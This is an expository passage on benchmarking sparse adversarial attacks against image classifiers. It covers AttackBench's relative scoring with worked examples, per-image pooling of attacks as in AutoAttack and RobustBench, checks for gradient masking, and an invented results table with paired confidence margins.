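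Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find the smallest limit at which they succeed. For attacks that limit the number of changed elements, AttackBench starts at $k=100$. It doubles $k$ after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then runs a binary search over the remaining range. It tests ten limits, so PGD-L0 gets about 100 gradient steps at each. Croce and colleagues ran PGD-L0 for 2,000 steps at a single limit in their 2022 ImageNet test.

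To score an attack, AttackBench compares it with the best result that any tested attack found for each image. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy before the attack, $\rho_a(k)$ its accuracy under attack $a$ with limit $k$, and $k_0$ the limit at which the best results together fool the model on every image. The score is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho k_0-\int_0^{k_0}\rho_a(k)\,dk}{\rho k_0-\int_0^{k_0}\rho_*(k)\,dk},$$

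where $\rho_*$ is the accuracy under the combined best results. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known change at every limit up to $k_0$.

For an invented case with three images that the model labels correctly, the score is easy to calculate by hand:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best known | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
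| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns give the number of changed elements. We set $k_0=10$, and the gain is how far a result falls below 10, or zero if the result is 10 or more. Attack A scores $13/15=87\%$ and attack B scores $11/15=73\%$.

The score depends strongly on the hardest image. If image 3 needed 1,000 changes with attack B and 1,400 with attack A, $k_0$ would be 1,000 and both attacks would score more than 99%, even with the results on the other two images unchanged. The full curves are therefore still worth printing beside the score.

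In AttackBench, PGD-L0 scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10, fourth of the five attacks of its kind, and 39.2% on ImageNet, where it came last. σ-zero scored 98.4% and 99.8%. Three of AttackBench's authors also worked on σ-zero, but the benchmark's code is public and runs each attack unaltered, so other researchers can check the ranking.

The CIFAR-10 scores vary a lot between models:

| Model | σ-zero | PGD-L0 |
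|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.2% | 51.0% |
| Certified defence, with a mathematical guarantee | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 99.2% | 42.6% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 96.7% | 91.0% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8% | 61.8% |

PGD-L0's score of 91.0% on the model with obscured gradients doesn't show that it found nearly the smallest possible changes. The score is relative to the best result among the attacks tested, and Cinà and colleagues tested only gradient-based attacks, leaving gradient-free ones to future work. If the defence hindered all the gradient-based attacks, their best result would be poor and a weak attack could still score well. Adding Sparse-RS, a gradient-free attack, to the comparison would test this.

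The unit of measurement may also lower PGD-L0's scores. AttackBench counts changes to individual colour values, while Croce and Hein's version of PGD-L0 limits the number of changed pixels. Unless the experimenters adapted the attack, a pixel changed in all three colour channels counts three times.

An equal number of passes didn't mean equal running time. On ImageNet, PGD-L0 took 1,680 seconds and σ-zero took 345, although PGD-L0 used fewer forward passes. A different implementation might narrow that gap, since Cinà and colleagues found large differences between implementations of the same attack. For example, the improved PGD for L1 limits scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its authors' code and about 26% with another library's. The library used five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller limits. A results table should therefore list the source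 of the code used for each row.

### The strongest result from any attack

Including weak attacks in the pool does no harm when the purpose is to estimate robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that deliberate attacks are necessary because random tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a capable attacker may find it much sooner.

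They recommend combining attacks image by image. If $c(a(x_i))$ is 1 when the model still labels image $i$ correctly after attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, the pooled accuracy is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c(a(x_i)).$$

An image counts as robust only if every attack failed on it.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's 2020 paper, applies this rule to a fixed set of attacks. It runs their improved PGD with two different loss functions, a white-box attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack. It includes Square Attack, which is black-box, for models on which the gradient attacks fall short, such as the MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues.

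RobustBench, a public ranking of models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. This gives every model the same minimum scrutiny, but it doesn't rank the attacks. Cinà and colleagues object that RobustBench tests each model at a single limit on perturbation size and ignores how much computation the attacks use. Testing at a single limit loses information, since the ranking of two models could reverse at another limit. Ignoring computation matters less, because the aim is to find adversarial images by any means.

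RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which limits the size of changes but not the number of changed pixels. RobustBench scores therefore don't estimate robustness to PGD-L0 or RLGPA. Sparse-AutoAttack estimates robustness to attacks with a pixel limit.

### Using black-box attacks to check white-box ones

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines for people who evaluate defences, not for people who propose black-box attacks. They advise evaluators to try at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, even if the threat model gives the attacker the weights.

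A gradient-free attack should usually do worse than white-box gradient attacks. It should also succeed on very few images where the gradient attacks fail, so the evaluator should compare results image by image as well as on average. If white-box attacks do worse than gradient-free ones, Carlini and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of gradient masking.

This inference is weaker for PGD-L0, because its search can fail even when its gradients are useful, as in the ImageNet comparison with Sparse-RS. The 2019 guidelines recommend attacks as starting points for L1, L2 and L∞ limits, but none for L0.

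Running another white-box attack helps distinguish a poor search by PGD-L0 from gradient masking. If σ-zero or Sparse-PGD succeeds where PGD-L0 fails, the gradients contain usable information and PGD-L0 searched badly. If every gradient attack fails and Sparse-RS succeeds, gradient masking becomes more plausible.

Other checks in the guidelines need only more runs of the same attack. If doubling the number of steps noticeably raises the success rate, the original run had too few steps. A larger perturbation limit should give more successes, and a very large one should reduce the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. For PGD-L0, a lower success rate at a larger limit would mean the search got stuck.

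A black-box attack can fail even when the model isn't robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks, and that altering a model's scores can defeat score-based attacks. Label-only attacks are harder for a defence to block by accident, but they need many more queries. A failed black-box attack therefore doesn't confirm that the white-box evaluation was sound.

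Later researchers kept much of this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. In most cases, the researchers looked for a loss function that gradient descent could follow, chose a way to minimise it, and revised both after each attempt. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) cites the 2019 guidelines along with later indicators that warn of a failed evaluation. AutoAttack and Sparse-AutoAttack each include a score-based attack but no label-only attack.

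### An invented results table that follows the rules

Suppose the first draft of a paper claims that a new label-only attack succeeds on 74% of images with 10,000 queries and "beats white-box PGD-L0", which succeeds on 71%. The authors then rewrite their results. They sampled 500 images and use the 400 that the model labels correctly for every attack. The attacks are targeted and may change up to 100 whole pixels.

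| What the attacker receives | Attack | Gradient steps | Queries | Time per image | Images fooled | Success rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | PGD-L0 | 2,000 | – | 30 s | 284 of 400 | 71.0 ± 4.4% |
| Weights | Other gradient attack | 2,000 | – | 30 s | 372 of 400 | 93.0 ± 2.5% |
| Scores | Random search | – | 10,000 | 50 s | 348 of 400 | 87.0 ± 3.3% |
| Top label | Older attack | – | 10,000 | 50 s | 220 of 400 | 55.0 ± 4.9% |
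| Top label | New attack | – | 10,000 | 60 s | 296 of 400 | 74.0 ± 4.3% |

The attacks in the two label-only rows can be ranked against each other. The new attack fools 76 more images than the older one with the same number of queries, a lead of 19 percentage points. It takes 20% longer, so the older attack should also be tested with 60 seconds of running time.

The lead over PGD-L0 is only 12 images. Since both attacks used the same images, the authors can count those on which only one attack succeeded. Suppose that the new attack alone fooled 40 and PGD-L0 alone fooled 28. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts, the 95% margin for the difference between the success rates is

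$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $n=400$, this gives a lead of 3.0 ± 4.0 points, which is compatible with no difference. Treating the samples as independent would have given a margin of 6.2 points. Calculating the smaller margin requires saving the result for every image.

The black-box attack's lead over PGD-L0 isn't clear, but the 40 images are still informative because PGD-L0 missed adversarial changes within its limit that an attacker with less access found. The other gradient attack fooled the model on 88 more images than PGD-L0 did, so saying that the black-box attack "beats white-box" would have been wrong in any case.

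Pooling the five rows gives an estimate of the model's robustness. If at least one attack succeeded on each of 384 of the 400 images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 16 of the original 500 images, or 3.2%. This number belongs below the table, not in the new attack's row.

### What the rules cost and where they conflict

At the times in the table, these results take just over 24 hours to produce, or 220 seconds for each of the 400 images, if no attack stops early and the runs don't overlap. Testing PGD-L0 at nine more pixel limits would add 30 hours. Halving the margins of error would require four times as many images, so the original table would take about four days.

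Matching access also takes programming time, since someone has to adapt the older attack, as Suya and colleagues did with Hybrid-Square. To measure time fairly, they ran one experiment at a time so that other jobs wouldn't distort the results, which keeps a machine from being used for anything else. Even then, the times apply only to similar hardware, while pass counts can be compared across machines.

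Counts of passes through the model omit any work done outside it, as PGD-L0's slow runs on ImageNet show. For a white-box reference, reporting both gradient steps and running time is more useful than reporting either alone, but neither replaces the query count of a black-box attack.

The guidelines conflict most clearly over when to stop an attack. AttackBench stops every attack at 2,000 passes, which is fair to attacks that must work within that limit but may cut off a slow one before it finishes. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to continue until more steps no longer help. Someone estimating robustness should follow their advice, while someone ranking attacks can satisfy both guidelines by plotting success against the number of passes until the curves level off.

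Advice on tuning conflicts in a similar way. AttackBench mostly runs attacks with their default settings, which keeps the work manageable for 102 implementations and prevents experimenters from favouring their own attack. Carlini and colleagues consider defaults insufficient for evaluating a new defence, because attack designers chose them for older models. If researchers tune a new black-box attack but leave PGD-L0 at its defaults, they follow neither approach. They could try the same number of settings for each attack on a separate set of images, although tuning PGD-L0 with 20 settings on 100 images would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds per run.
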